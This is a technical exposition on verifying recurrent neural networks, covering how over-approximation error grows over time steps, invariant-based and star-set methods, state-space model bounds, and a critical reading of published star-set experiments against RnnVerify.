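A count of certified inputs also does not distinguish vulnerable inputs from robust ones that the verifier failed to certify. If a verifier certifies 60 of 100 inputs, the other 40 may all be vulnerable, in which case a tighter enclosure would not help. If attacks succeed on 25 of those 40, the verifier has missed at most 15 robust inputs. Because each input counts only as certified or not, a tighter enclosure raises the count only if it certifies another input.

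The largest certified perturbation avoids some of these problems, because it gives each input a number and does not depend on one choice of ε. Verifiers usually find it by binary search, which takes ten runs per input to narrow a range of 0.1 to 0.0001. The search assumes that a verifier that succeeds at one ε will also succeed at every smaller one. A property that holds at one ε always holds at smaller ones, but a verifier that chooses its lines by a heuristic may occasionally fail to prove it at a smaller ε after succeeding at a larger one. The result is still valid, though it may not be the largest possible.

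Attacks also give an upper bound on the largest ε for which a property holds. In the example, the square certifies that the two units never sum to more than 1.5 for any ε up to 0.75, and an attack can find a violation at any ε above 1.5. Without the exact set, we would know only that the true limit lies between 0.75 and 1.5.

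## How approximation error grows over time steps

The excess in an over-approximation may shrink, grow slowly or grow exponentially over an RNN's time steps, depending on the network's weights and on how much information the verifier keeps about earlier steps.

### The example network over many steps

Let every input of the example network again lie anywhere in [−1, 1], and let $s_t$ be the sum of its two units after step $t$. The two pre-activations are $s_{t-1}/2 + x_t$ and $s_{t-1}/2 - x_t$. If $|x_t|$ is at most $s_{t-1}/2$, neither pre-activation is negative, so the input cancels out and the sum stays the same. If $|x_t|$ is larger, one unit outputs zero and the other outputs $s_{t-1}/2 + |x_t|$. One formula covers both cases:

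$$s_t = \max\big(s_{t-1},\; s_{t-1}/2 + |x_t|\big)$$

Let $S$ be the largest possible sum before a step. If $S$ is at most 2, the largest possible sum after the step is $S/2 + 1$. Starting from 0, this gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. After $t$ steps the maximum is $2 - 2^{1-t}$, which approaches 2 but never reaches it.

A verifier that uses boxes keeps a separate upper bound for each unit, and its $S$ is the sum of the two bounds. Either pre-activation can reach $S/2 + 1$, so both units get that bound and the new sum is $S + 2$. The sum grows without limit through 2, 4, 6 and so on. These values would be correct if the two units received separate inputs. In the real network, an input of 1 pushes the first unit up and the second down, and a box cannot represent that relationship.

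Triangles do better. Suppose the approximate star algorithm has found that the old sum $s$ lies between 0 and $S$. Both pre-activations then range from $l = -1$ to $u = S/2 + 1$, and they add up to $s$. Adding the upper edges of the two triangles gives

$$y_1 + y_2 \;\le\; \frac{u(a_1 + 1)}{u+1} + \frac{u(a_2 + 1)}{u+1} \;=\; \frac{u(s+2)}{u+1}$$

The right-hand side is largest at $s = S$, where it equals

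$$\frac{(S+2)^2}{S+4} \;=\; S + \frac{4}{S+4}$$

The star contains a point with this sum, at an input of 0, so the sum is the algorithm's bound. Its values are 1, 1.8, about 2.49 and about 3.11.

When the input is 0, the real network leaves the sum at $S$, with $S/2$ in each unit if the units started equal, but the triangles allow each unit to exceed its true output by $2/(S+4)$. The network never lowers the sum, so this excess remains and the next step adds more. The additions shrink as $S$ grows, because a pre-activation of $S/2$ lies further towards the right-hand corner of its triangle, where the triangle is thin. However, each step still increases $(S+4)^2$ by slightly more than 8, so the bound keeps growing, roughly with the square root of the number of time steps.

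| Step | Exact maximum | Triangles | Triangles, estimated ranges | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.49 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 3.11 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 6.00 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | just under 2 | 9.46 | 20 | 40 |

In the fourth column, the star algorithm uses quick estimates instead of linear programs to find the neurons' ranges, and solves a linear program only for the final sum. The estimates ignore the constraint that keeps the two units from being large together, so $u$ is too high and the triangles are too big. The bound equals the step number, which is half the box bound but still grows linearly.

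At every time step, the two units sum to at most 2.5. The verifier can prove this only at step 1 with boxes, and only for the first three steps with triangles. After that, it returns UNKNOWN with either.

### Forgetting how values depend on each other

Concretisation replaces an intermediate set with a simpler enclosure that doesn't record how the set's values depend on earlier ones. The verifier then treats the hidden state as a new input that can take any value in the enclosure.

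Putting a box around the result of each step can cancel all the benefit of a good relaxation. Suppose a verifier uses triangles within each step of the example but puts the smallest box around the result before the next step. After step 1, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) becomes the unit square, which includes (1, 1). Step 2 therefore starts from a sum of up to 2 instead of 1, and each unit can reach 2. The smallest box around that result has a largest sum of 4, and the verifier then gets the same 6, 8 and 10 as one that never used triangles.

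In this example, adding a single face that limits the sum of the two units is enough for the verifier to get 1, 1.8 and 2.49 again, the same as with the full star. This works because the next step depends on the old hidden state only through its sum. In a network with a less regular matrix $W$, the next step depends on many different combinations of the old values, so it is much harder to guess which faces to keep.

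### Recursive and one-shot analysis

Chen and colleagues compare two ways of bounding a state many steps ahead. A recursive analysis computes a concrete enclosure of the state after every step and uses it as the input set for the next. A one-shot analysis gives the verifier all the steps as one unrolled network and encloses only the final state. Their definition of a system allows a new disturbance at each step, so it covers a hidden state that receives a new input at each step.

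The one-shot enclosure provably lies inside the recursive one if the verifier is separable. A separable verifier solves an optimisation problem in which each layer has its own constraints, and the constraints of different layers share no auxiliary variables. Verifiers that use mixed-integer programs, triangle relaxations, or linear upper and lower bounds substituted backwards from the output are all separable.

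The proof compares the two optimisation problems. A solution of the one-shot problem gives every neuron a value at every step, subject to all the constraints. The recursive problem for the last step drops the constraints on the earlier steps and only requires the intermediate state to lie in its enclosure. The intermediate state of any one-shot solution lies in this enclosure, because the verifier built it to contain every state that satisfies the earlier constraints. The later values satisfy the later constraints, so every one-shot solution also solves the recursive problem, with the same output. The recursive problem's maximum is therefore at least as high as the one-shot maximum, and its minimum at least as low. The same argument applies each time the verifier concretises.

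This argument assumes that both analyses use the same constraints for each neuron. In practice the recursive analysis has looser bounds $l$ and $u$, but the theorem still holds for triangle relaxations because the triangle for a wider range contains the one for a narrower range. Some verifiers choose the slope of a lower line based on $l$ and $u$, so the two analyses might use different lines, with neither relaxation containing the other. The proof does not cover that case.

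One-shot analysis does not give smaller boxes than step-by-step analysis with every verifier, even though it starts from the exact description of all the steps. Chen and colleagues trained a ReLU network to imitate the two-variable Rayleigh–Duffing oscillator and bounded it by two methods. The one-shot boxes were smaller with backward substitution, but they were already larger at the second step with forward propagation, which carries linear bounds from the input towards the output. Chen and colleagues could not identify a separable problem that forward propagation solves, so the theorem does not apply to it. Restarting from a box may help such a method because it discards linear bounds that have become loose.

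One-shot analysis can produce much tighter boxes than recursive analysis. In one test, a network with two layers of 100 ReLU units imitated a cart balancing a pole, with 0.05 seconds per step. With triangle relaxations and linear programs, the recursive boxes became too large to be useful within eight steps, while the one-shot boxes were still informative after 30. Over eight steps, the solver needed 161.3 seconds for the one-shot analysis and 3.1 seconds for the recursive one.

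As a compromise, a verifier can analyse a few steps together, concretise, and start again. Chen and colleagues advise making these blocks as long as time and memory allow. They show on the oscillator that enclosures with eight faces leave a smaller gap between one-shot and step-by-step analysis than boxes with four. Neither longer blocks nor more faces can make up for a relaxation that is too weak. On a second cart-pole model, with backward substitution instead of linear programs, the one-shot bounds were tighter, but after three steps both analyses were too loose to use.

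Star-set analysis proceeds one time step at a time, like a recursive analysis, but it does not concretise. The star keeps every earlier weight and constraint, so if the neuron ranges are exact, the result is as tight as a one-shot analysis with triangle relaxations.

### Invariants that cover every step at once

To stop the cost from growing with the horizon, a verifier has to describe all the steps with one set of fixed size. RnnVerify, the tool that Jacoby and colleagues built, does this with invariants, which are statements that hold at the start and remain true after every step. Its invariants bound each hidden unit by a straight line in time:

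$$\alpha_l\, t \;\le\; h_t \;\le\; \alpha_u\, t$$

RnnVerify first builds a "snapshot network", a feedforward network almost the same size as the RNN. The old hidden values become ordinary inputs, and one extra input stands for the time. The tool then asks a verifier for feedforward networks two things:

1. If the bounds hold before a step, do they also hold after it? If not, they are too narrow to be an invariant and RnnVerify has to widen them.
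2. If the old hidden values lie anywhere within the bounds, can the snapshot network break the property at any time up to the horizon? If it can, the bounds may be too wide, so RnnVerify tries narrower ones.

When the first answer is yes and the second is no, the property holds for the RNN.

In the example network, suppose each unit is at most $\alpha(t-1)$ before step $t$. The sum is then at most $2\alpha(t-1)$, so a pre-activation can reach $\alpha(t-1) + 1$. This stays within $\alpha t$ only if $\alpha$ is at least 1. The tightest invariant of this shape therefore bounds each unit by $t$ and the sum by $2t$, the same bounds that the boxes give. RnnVerify's second query treats the last step exactly, which lowers the bound on the sum to $2(t-1)$ from step 2 onwards.

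Jacoby and colleagues saw the same weakness in trained networks, where the straight-line bounds grow over time but the hidden values usually do not grow much. For the speaker-recognition network with eight hidden units in a single recurrent layer, RnnVerify proved all 25 inputs robust at horizon 2, five at horizon 3 and two at every horizon from 4 to 20. Across six networks, it proved 1,919 of 2,850 queries, with a median time of 5.4 seconds. The other 931 were inconclusive.

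RnnVerify's running time also depends somewhat on the horizon. When a layer has several hidden units, changing the bound on one can invalidate the bounds on the others, so RnnVerify chooses them all together with a mixed-integer linear program. The program includes every time step up to the horizon, but only for one layer at a time. Solving it was never the bottleneck in the experiments, where checking the invariants took 85% of the time. On a smaller network, RnnVerify answered a 180-step query in 2.5 seconds.

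An invariant's shape matters more than its size. A good invariant for the example network is that both units are non-negative and their sum is at most 2. If the old sum is at most 2, then $s/2 + |x|$ is at most 2 as well, so the new sum is too. Checking this single step proves the bound for every horizon. RnnVerify cannot find this invariant because it bounds each unit separately. Triangle relaxations could not confirm it either, since they always allow the sum to rise from $S$ to $S + 4/(S+4)$. The check requires treating two ReLUs exactly over one step, which takes little compute. The polytope invariants that Zhang and colleagues used on the moving-dots task can have this kind of shape, but their method has to list the polytope's faces.

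### Did RnnVerify give wrong answers?

On the small speaker-recognition network, Jacoby and colleagues reported that all 25 inputs were robust at every horizon from 2 to 20, with a perturbation bound of 0.01. Tran and colleagues used the same inputs and bound and found counterexamples for 4 inputs at horizon 5, 9 at horizon 10, 6 at horizon 15 and 12 at horizon 20. They also ran RnnVerify with a bound of 1, and it still classified all 25 inputs as robust.

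However, the two groups checked different properties. The network scores 20 possible speakers and picks the highest scorer. Tran and colleagues checked whether any other speaker could score highest. Jacoby and colleagues checked only whether the runner-up on the original input could overtake the first. If a third speaker overtakes both, the network is not robust in the first sense, yet RnnVerify can correctly report that the runner-up never wins. In one published counterexample, the label changes from speaker 1 to speaker 10, but the paper does not mention whether speaker 10 was the runner-up.

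The 12 counterexamples therefore do not show that RnnVerify was wrong. RNSVerify, the complete tool based on unrolling, also found no violation when Jacoby and colleagues ran it on their narrower queries, which suggests that RnnVerify's answers at 0.01 may well have been right.

The result at a bound of 1 is harder to explain, because changes that large should let the runner-up overtake the winner for at least one of 25 inputs. An error in the tool or in how it was run could plausibly explain the result, but the published results do not show that there was one. Jacoby and colleagues report a few inconsistent results on the larger networks in their appendix, which they attribute to numerical instability in the underlying solvers.

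Neither group appears to have published a reply or correction. The question would be fairly easy to settle by running the network on the counterexamples to see which speaker scores highest, then attacking the runner-up query directly at a bound of 1. Until then, RnnVerify's proofs deserve some caution.

### When the error stays bounded

Suppose that each step multiplies any existing error by at most $\rho$ and adds a new error of at most $e$. After $T$ steps, the total error is at most

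$$e\,(1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \cdots + \rho^{T-1}) \;=\; e\,\frac{1 - \rho^T}{1 - \rho} \;<\; \frac{e}{1 - \rho} \quad \text{if } 0 \le \rho < 1$$

If the network is contracting, meaning that it shrinks old differences at every step ($\rho < 1$), the error bound levels off however long the sequence is. If $\rho = 1$, the bound grows in proportion to the sequence length $T$, and if $\rho > 1$, it grows exponentially with $T$.

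For a ReLU network, $\rho$ can be the spectral norm of $W$, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. ReLU never moves two points further apart, so it cannot make $\rho$ larger. In the example network, the spectral norm is 1. Two hidden states with sums of 1 and 0.5 keep those sums forever if all later inputs are 0, so differences between states need not shrink over time.

Reducing every entry of $W$ from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the norm to 0.8 and changes the outcome for all three methods:

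| Largest sum | Rule for one step | Limit for long sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | $0.4S + 1$ | 1.67 |
| Triangles | $2(0.4S+1)^2/(0.4S+2)$ | 3.09 |
| Boxes | $0.8S + 2$ | 10 |

The box limit is again the sum of a geometric series, $2/(1 - 0.8) = 10$. The bounds are still loose, but a verifier can now prove that the sum never exceeds 3.1 for sequences of any length.

The formula assumes that $e$ does not grow. This assumption can fail with triangles, because a wider set can have wider pre-activation ranges, which produce larger triangles. In the example, $l$ stays at −1, which keeps the new error at each neuron below 1.

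Hamelbeck and Schiffer's Lipschitz bounds depend on contraction. They note that no single Lipschitz constant can hold for every horizon if the effect of a perturbation does not fade. They therefore penalised a spectral norm above 1 during training and stopped training only once the norm was below 1. A norm below 1 is sufficient for a bounded reachable set, but it is not necessary, because the original example network has a norm of exactly 1 and stays below 2.

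Their method compares two runs of the unrolled network. The slope of tanh always lies between 0 and 1, so if a neuron's pre-activation differs by $\Delta a$ between the two runs, its output differs by a $\Delta h$ that satisfies

$$\Delta h\,(\Delta a - \Delta h) \;\ge\; 0$$

The method multiplies each of these inequalities by a non-negative weight, adds them, and searches for the weights that give the smallest provable Lipschitz constant. This search is a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose constraints require a matrix to have no positive eigenvalues. The matrix covers all the time steps, so it grows with the horizon. Each solution bounds only the last output, so bounding every output of a sequence requires solving a separate program for each length.

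The measured constants are highest for short sequences, where a change in the initial hidden state still affects the output, then fall and settle at around ten steps, as one would expect from contracting networks. In the worst 100-step example that the gradient search found, the two input sequences differ only near the end. The gap between the certified bound and the search result also levels off, at the roughly 30% reported above. Adding the constraint that inputs lie between −1 and 1 improved the bound by only 1.1% on average, probably because tanh is steepest near zero.

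Contraction does not guarantee that the verifier's own error will stay bounded. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give a simple case with two hidden values, no activation function and an input between −ε and ε:

$$h_t = 0.6\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} h_{t-1} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} x_t$$

Each step turns the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to about 0.85 times its length, so the true state never gets further than about 4.7ε from zero. But an upright box has to be about 1.41 times as wide as a square turned by 45 degrees to contain it, so the box grows by 20% per step (0.85 × 1.41 ≈ 1.2). After $t$ steps, its half-width is $2.5\,\varepsilon\,(1.2^t - 1)$, which is 93ε at step 20 and about 200 million ε at step 100.

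This is called the wrapping effect. It occurs because boxes depend on the absolute values of the weights, so positive and negative weights no longer cancel. A star set would follow this system exactly, because nothing needs to be relaxed, but it would gain a coefficient at every step. A disk takes a fixed amount of memory and is unchanged by rotation, so its radius stays within the same 4.7ε.

### Sequences of unlimited length

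The choice of shape therefore has to suit the network's recurrence. Xie and Alanwar study this for state-space models such as Mamba, which also read a sequence with a hidden state of fixed size. In Mamba, each hidden value follows a simple rule of its own:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad 0 \le a_t < 1$$

The network computes $a_t$ and $u_t$ from the inputs without using the previous hidden state. A higher previous value never leads to a lower new one, and no hidden value depends on the previous values of others in its layer. So once the verifier has intervals for $a_t$ and $u_t$, propagating the tightest possible hidden-state interval through one step gives the tightest possible interval for the next, and the recurrence adds no error of its own.

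If the intervals for $a_t$ and $u_t$ are the same at every step, the interval for $h_t$ settles around a centre $c^*$ with the half-width

$$r^* = \frac{\delta_a |c^*| + \delta_u}{1 - \bar a}$$

Here $\delta_a$ and $\delta_u$ are the half-widths of the intervals for $a_t$ and $u_t$, and $\bar a$ is the largest possible value of $a_t$. This is again the geometric series, and the time needed to compute it doesn't depend on the number of steps. Xie and Alanwar extend the idea to several layers and to a block of text that repeats any number of times, with different perturbations in each copy.

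They tested it on small two-layer models that classify film reviews, placing neutral text before each review and perturbing every word vector slightly. They measured looseness as the drop in classification margin that the boxes allow, divided by the drop predicted from the network's gradients. For Mamba and two similar designs, lengthening the neutral text from 256 to 4,096 words multiplied the median looseness by between 0.69 and 1.06, so the error did not build up over time. Looseness was still very high, from about 500 to 178,000, because the intervals for $a_t$ and $u_t$ were very loose.

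For models whose hidden values rotate, as in the 45-degree example, boxes failed completely, and their looseness was about $5 \times 10^{65}$ even with no neutral text. The looseness of disks on the same models stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 at every length. Using disks, the verifier certified about 90% of the reviews for infinitely long contexts at an ε of $10^{-8}$.

Boxes also failed on LSTMs and on gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler kind of gated network. When only one word was perturbed, the largest perturbation that boxes could certify fell within 16 steps to about 0.01% or less of its starting value. The interval calculation was expanding even though most of these networks were contracting on the reviews. Xie and Alanwar also constructed a contracting LSTM with two hidden units. Its true reachable set shrinks as ε shrinks, but its box eventually becomes at least 0.94 wide for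 any ε above zero.

The tightest certificates for unlimited length cover only the limit of infinitely many repetitions and no finite number. At an ε of $10^{-8}$, they certified between 84% and 93.5% of reviews for Mamba and the similar designs. A version that covers every number of repetitions, including none, certified at most 0.5%.

Xie and Alanwar got much better results by training one of the Mamba-like designs to keep the second kind of certificate, this time when words were replaced by synonyms. They also limited how slowly its hidden values could fade. The resulting models classified 83.7% of reviews correctly on average and had certificates for any number of repetitions on 72.2%.

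A short horizon can be misleading when a network's hidden values change slowly. If $a_t$ is close to 1 in Mamba, each input adds almost nothing, so the interval barely widens over a few hundred words, but it can still reach its full width over an unlimited sequence. Training that measures robustness only on short inputs can therefore lower the loss by slowing these values down, without making the network more robust on long sequences.

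Limiting how long the values take to fade prevents this, but it also limits memory. After 4,096 words of neutral text, the trained models that combined this limit with the certificate retained no detectable trace of the review they had read. On a separate task that required memory, the certificates still held with little loss of memory only when the limit was twice the span the network had to remember. The geometric series explains this conflict. The error stays bounded because old perturbations fade, and old information fades at the same rate.

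## Accuracy against computing time in the star-set experiments

In the approximate star method of Tran and colleagues, the relaxation factor controls how many of the neurons' ranges are computed with linear programs (LPs) rather than quick estimates. In experiments on six speaker-recognition networks, the method proved about a quarter more properties at its most precise setting than at its fastest. The extra time averaged less than a tenth of a second per input on some networks and more than eight minutes on another.

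### Two ways to find a neuron's range

Write a neuron's pre-activation as $c + v_1\alpha_1 + \cdots + v_m\alpha_m$, where each weight $\alpha_i$ of the star lies between $\underline{\alpha}_i$ and $\overline{\alpha}_i$. To optimise its range, the method solves two LPs subject to all the star's constraints, including the triangles at earlier neurons. The estimate uses only the bounds of the individual weights. Its upper end is

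$$c + \sum_{v_i > 0} v_i\,\overline{\alpha}_i + \sum_{v_i < 0} v_i\,\underline{\alpha}_i$$

and its lower end swaps the two kinds of bound. This takes one multiplication per weight. *NNV* already used such estimates to reduce the number of LPs for feedforward networks.

At step 2 of the example network, the first neuron's pre-activation is $(\alpha_2 + \alpha_3)/2 + \alpha_4$. The weights $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ are the two old hidden values, each between 0 and 1, and $\alpha_4$ is the new input, between −1 and 1. The estimate uses only these ranges and gives bounds of −1 and 2. The LPs also use the triangles from step 1, which keep $\alpha_2 + \alpha_3$ at or below 1, so their bounds are −1 and 1.5. The neuron's new triangle has an area of 1 with the estimate and 0.75 with the LPs.

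The estimate is exact if every earlier neuron is stable. Stable neurons add no constraints, so the weights still range over the original input box, and a linear function on a box reaches its extremes at corners. The estimate becomes loose only when some earlier neurons are unstable, because it leaves out their triangle constraints.

A loose estimate can also make the method treat a stable neuron as unstable. Suppose a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha_2 + \alpha_3 - 1.2)$. Solving the LPs shows that its pre-activation never exceeds −0.2, so its output is always zero. Under the estimate, the pre-activation can reach 0.8, so the method adds an unnecessary weight and three constraints to the star.

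### The relaxation factor

At a factor of 0, the method optimises the range of every neuron that the estimates show as unstable, and at 1 it uses estimates for all of them. At values in between, it estimates all the ranges in a layer, ranks the unstable neurons by how much error their triangles might add, and optimises the ranges of those ranked highest.

The published selection rule appears to reverse the stated meaning of the relaxation factor, RF. If a layer has $N$ unstable neurons, the pseudocode optimises the first $\mathrm{RF} \times N$ in the ranking, so a factor of 0 would optimise none and a factor of 1 would optimise all. Optimising the first $(1 - \mathrm{RF}) \times N$ would match the stated meaning. The experiments evidently followed the stated meaning, because a factor of 1 was the fastest setting and proved the least. The mix-up may come from earlier work on networks that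 label each pixel of an image, where Tran and colleagues described the factor as selecting the percentage of LPs to solve.

Full relaxation loses more tightness than the wider triangles alone would cause. According to Tran and colleagues, at a factor of 1 the method solves no LPs, even for the final robustness check. The star still stores the triangle constraints, but the method doesn't use them, so it in effect treats each unstable neuron's output as an independent interval. In the example network, where both neurons are unstable at every step, the bound on the sum of the two units is 2, 4 and 6 over the first three steps, the same as with boxes. A final LP would reduce these bounds to 1, 2 and 3.

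In a network with many stable neurons, full relaxation is still better than boxes. A stable neuron's output remains a linear function of the earlier weights, so the estimate can account for values that cancel.

### The score that ranks the neurons

Tran and colleagues say they rank neurons by the area of each neuron's triangle, which is $-lu/2$, but the printed score is $u(u-l)/2$. This is the whole area between the chord and the horizontal axis, so it includes the region below the line $y = a$, which the triangle relaxation excludes.

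| Estimated range | Printed score | Triangle's area |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 2 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −2 to 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.1 |

The printed score ranks the first neuron above the second, although the second's triangle has five times the area. Optimising the first neuron's range can remove at most 0.1 of area, even if the LPs show that the neuron is stable. The first and third neurons also get very different scores, though their triangles are equal in area, because the score ranks mostly active neurons above mostly inactive ones.

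If the code uses the printed score, it may solve LPs for the wrong neurons. The resulting set is still sound, because both kinds of range contain every possible pre-activation. The score has no effect at a factor of 0 or 1, because there is nothing to choose. Even the correct area is only a rough guide, since a smaller area around each neuron can produce a looser output, as in the sigmoid example.

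### Six networks and 2,850 queries

The six networks are named for the sizes of their recurrent layers. N4,2 has four units in the first layer and two in the second, while N4,0 has only one recurrent layer. Tran and colleagues used the same 25 inputs as Jacoby and colleagues, with a perturbation bound of 0.01 and every horizon from 2 to 20, which makes 2,850 queries across the six networks. They compared their method with RnnVerify, the invariant-based tool whose verdicts are in some doubt.

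| Method | Reported proofs | Share of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Stars, factor 0 | 2,463 | 86% |
| RnnVerify | 2,191 | 77% |
| Stars, factor 1 | 1,978 | 69% |

Tran and colleagues report that RnnVerify proved 1,241 queries on the four largest networks, but this figure is probably too high, because their row-by-row results add up to 968. They also say that it proved all 950 queries on the two smallest networks. Adding 968 and 950 gives 1,918, one fewer than the 1,919 that Jacoby and colleagues reported. The star method's reported totals for the four largest networks are much closer to the sums of their rows, at 1,672 against 1,666 for a factor of 0 and 1,277 against 1,252 for a factor of 1.

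With the lower figure, stars without relaxation proved about 28% more than RnnVerify, rather than the reported 12.5%. Fully relaxed stars did slightly better than RnnVerify, rather than 9.7% worse. The star method also had to prove a stricter property than RnnVerify did.

### What the extra time bought

Each cell in the next table gives the number of inputs proved robust, out of 25, and the average time per input.

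| Network | Horizon | RnnVerify | Factor 0 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2,0 | 20 | 25, 4.98 s | 23, 0.08 s | 23, 0.07 s | 23, 0.05 s |
| N2,2 | 20 | 25, 8.31 s | 9, 91.68 s | 8, 109.67 s | 6, 0.28 s |
| N4,0 | 20 | 12, 150.75 s | 25, 0.13 s | 25, 0.12 s | 24, 0.05 s |
| N4,2 | 20 | 15, 14.07 s | 18, 14.28 s | 18, 10.41 s | 15, 0.33 s |
| N4,4 | 10 | 8, 1.16 s | 25, 4.17 s | 23, 6.58 s | 14, 0.05 s |
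| N4,4 | 15 | 8, 1.81 s | 25, 69.82 s | 17, 113.62 s | 13, 0.14 s |
| N4,4 | 20 | 8, 2.61 s | 21, 509.02 s | 15, 436.16 s | 12, 0.43 s |
| N8,0 | 20 | 2, 14.37 s | 17, 10.60 s | 17, 12.63 s | 9, 0.07 s |

On N4,0, the choice of factor hardly matters. Optimising every range takes 0.08 seconds longer than estimating them all and proves one more input. Most of the neurons were probably stable, because 0.13 seconds is too short to solve hundreds of LPs of this size. With few unstable neurons, the estimates are also nearly exact.

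On N4,4, the relaxation factor strongly affects both accuracy and computing time. At horizon 15, full relaxation takes 0.14 seconds per input and proves 13 of the 25 inputs, while optimising every range (a factor of 0) proves all 25 but takes about 500 times as long. With a factor of 0, doubling the horizon from 10 to 20 increases the time more than 120-fold, as longer horizons bring more neurons to check and larger LPs.

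The number of recurrent units does not predict the computing time. N8,0 and N4,4 both have eight recurrent units, but at horizon 20 and a factor of 0, N4,4 takes 48 times as long. N2,2 has as many recurrent units as N4,0 and takes about 700 times as long. In these experiments, adding a second recurrent layer increased computing time much more than widening the first layer did, but only six networks were tested, so differences in their trained weights could explain part of this.

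The star method also proves the least relative to RnnVerify on N2,2. At horizon 20, it leaves 16 of the 25 inputs undecided even with every range optimised. Some of those inputs may be vulnerable. Exact results would settle this, but Tran and colleagues report exact results only for their separate small network.

The number of proofs can also rise with the horizon. On N8,0 with a factor of 0, proofs succeed for 16 inputs at horizon 7 and 20 at horizon 11. Each horizon is a separate query about the network's output at the last step, and the highest output may exceed the others by a larger margin at step 11 than at step 7.

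In Tran and colleagues' experiments on N8,0, larger perturbation bounds increased the computing time at every factor except 1, where it stayed the same. A larger bound widens the pre-activation ranges and makes more neurons unstable, so more LPs have to be solved. At a factor of 1 there are no LPs.

A user can run the fast setting (a factor of 1) on all the inputs and the slow one (a factor of 0) only on those left undecided. This gives the same proofs as running the slow setting on every input, because the slow setting would prove everything that the fast one does. Its set lies inside the fast setting's set, since narrower ranges produce smaller triangles inside the larger ones. For N4,4 at horizon 15, 12 inputs would be left for the slow setting. If they took the average time, the total would be about 14 minutes instead of 29, with the same 25 proofs. They would probably take longer than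 average, since inputs that need LPs tend to have more unstable neurons.

### Why a middle setting can be slower and looser

On N4,4, a factor of 0.5 was slower than a factor of 0 at every horizon from 6 to 18. At horizon 15, it took 63% longer and proved eight fewer inputs.

The likely cause is that estimates create extra work later. An estimated range makes a neuron's triangle larger and raises the upper bound on its new weight. The next layer's estimates use that bound, so they become wider too, and more neurons appear unstable. Each additional neuron that appears unstable adds a weight and three constraints to every later LP, and joins the list of neurons whose ranges the method may choose to optimise. In an RNN, this happens again at every time step.

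A rough calculation shows how little it takes to cancel the saving. Suppose there are $U$ unstable neurons, the method optimises a share $p$ of their ranges, and the time for one LP grows in proportion to $U$. The total time is then proportional to

$$p \times U \times U = pU^2$$

Halving $p$ halves the time only if $U$ stays the same. If $U$ grows by 41%, $U^2$ doubles, which cancels the saving. If the time per LP grows faster than $U$, a smaller increase in $U$ is enough to cancel it. At a factor of 1, $p$ is zero, so the method stays fast even though the stars are larger. Tran and colleagues do not report the numbers of unstable neurons at each setting, which are needed to test this explanation directly.

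The ranking could be adding to the problem. At a factor of 0.5, the score determines which ranges stay loose, and the score as printed can leave the largest triangles unchanged. A better ranking might therefore make the middle settings more useful.

Middle settings sometimes help. On N4,2 at horizon 20, the method proved the same 18 inputs with a factor of 0.5 as with a factor of 0, in 27% less time. On N8,0 at the same horizon, it also proved the same number with both factors, but 0.5 took 19% longer. The two extremes are easier to use because there is no reliable way to tell in advance whether a middle setting will save time.

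### How much faster than RnnVerify?

The abstract of Tran and colleagues describes the approximate method as 100 to 5,000 times faster than the state of the art. This holds for many of the queries, mostly at a factor of 1. Their full results cover five of the networks at 19 horizons each, which makes 95 comparisons with RnnVerify:

| Speed compared with RnnVerify | Factor 0 | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|
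| At least 100 times faster | 41 of 95 | 67 of 95 |
| Faster or about equal, but by less than 100 times | 42 of 95 | 28 of 95 |
| Clearly slower | 12 of 95 | 0 of 95 |

The largest ratio is 4,981, for N4,0 at horizon 19 with full relaxation. The smallest with full relaxation is 6, for N4,4 at horizon 20. Without relaxation, the star method was clearly slower than RnnVerify in 12 cases, all on N4,4 from horizon 9 onwards, and took 195 times as long at horizon 20. The full results omit N2,2, but in the paper's shorter table, stars without relaxation took about twice as long as RnnVerify on that network at horizon 15 and 11 times as long at horizon 20.

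These ratios compare the time to reach any answer, including an inconclusive one. On N4,4, RnnVerify's average time fell from 6.05 seconds at horizon 5 to 0.87 at horizon 7, while its number of proofs fell from 25 to eight. It was faster partly because it stopped sooner without a proof. At horizon 15, the star method took 39 times as long as RnnVerify and proved three times as many inputs. On N4,0, the star method was much faster and also proved more inputs.

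### Sparse star sets

The slow cases involve large stars, and most of the entries in a large star's constraint matrix can be zero. In the example network, each step adds six constraints and three weights, one for the input and two for the neurons. At step 20 the constraint matrix has 120 rows and 60 columns, or 7,200 entries. Each constraint involves only the current input, the two hidden values from the step before and the neuron's own new weight, so only 352 of the entries, about 5%, are non-zero.

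Choi, Li and colleagues continued the work on stars for RNNs in *Reachability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), and Zhang and Xu credit sparse star sets with making the approach scale better. Tran, Choi and colleagues, in *StarV*, describe the version in the group's newer verification tool. It makes three changes:

- It removes dependent basis vectors, which the star does not need to store separately.
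- It stores the constraint matrix in compressed sparse column format, which records only the non-zero entries and their positions.
- It can reduce the number of weights according to their depth, so that the star does not keep growing with every operation.

Compressed storage describes exactly the same set, so it loses no tightness, but removing weights loses some because it is a partial form of concretisation.

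The tool supports simple RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs. Tran and colleagues tested sparse stars on one LSTM and one GRU that classify handwritten digits, over a horizon of only two steps, compared with up to 20 for the speaker-recognition networks. On both networks, the setting that found ranges with LPs proved the most inputs robust, and the settings with estimated ranges or fewer weights proved fewer. Auto_LiRPA, a verifier based on linear bounds, matched the LP setting at small perturbations but proved fewer inputs robust than that setting as the perturbations grew. At a perturbation bound of 0.025, even the setting with estimated ranges proved more inputs robust than auto_LiRPA on the LSTM. POPQORN, an earlier verifier for RNNs, was the loosest method in the comparison.

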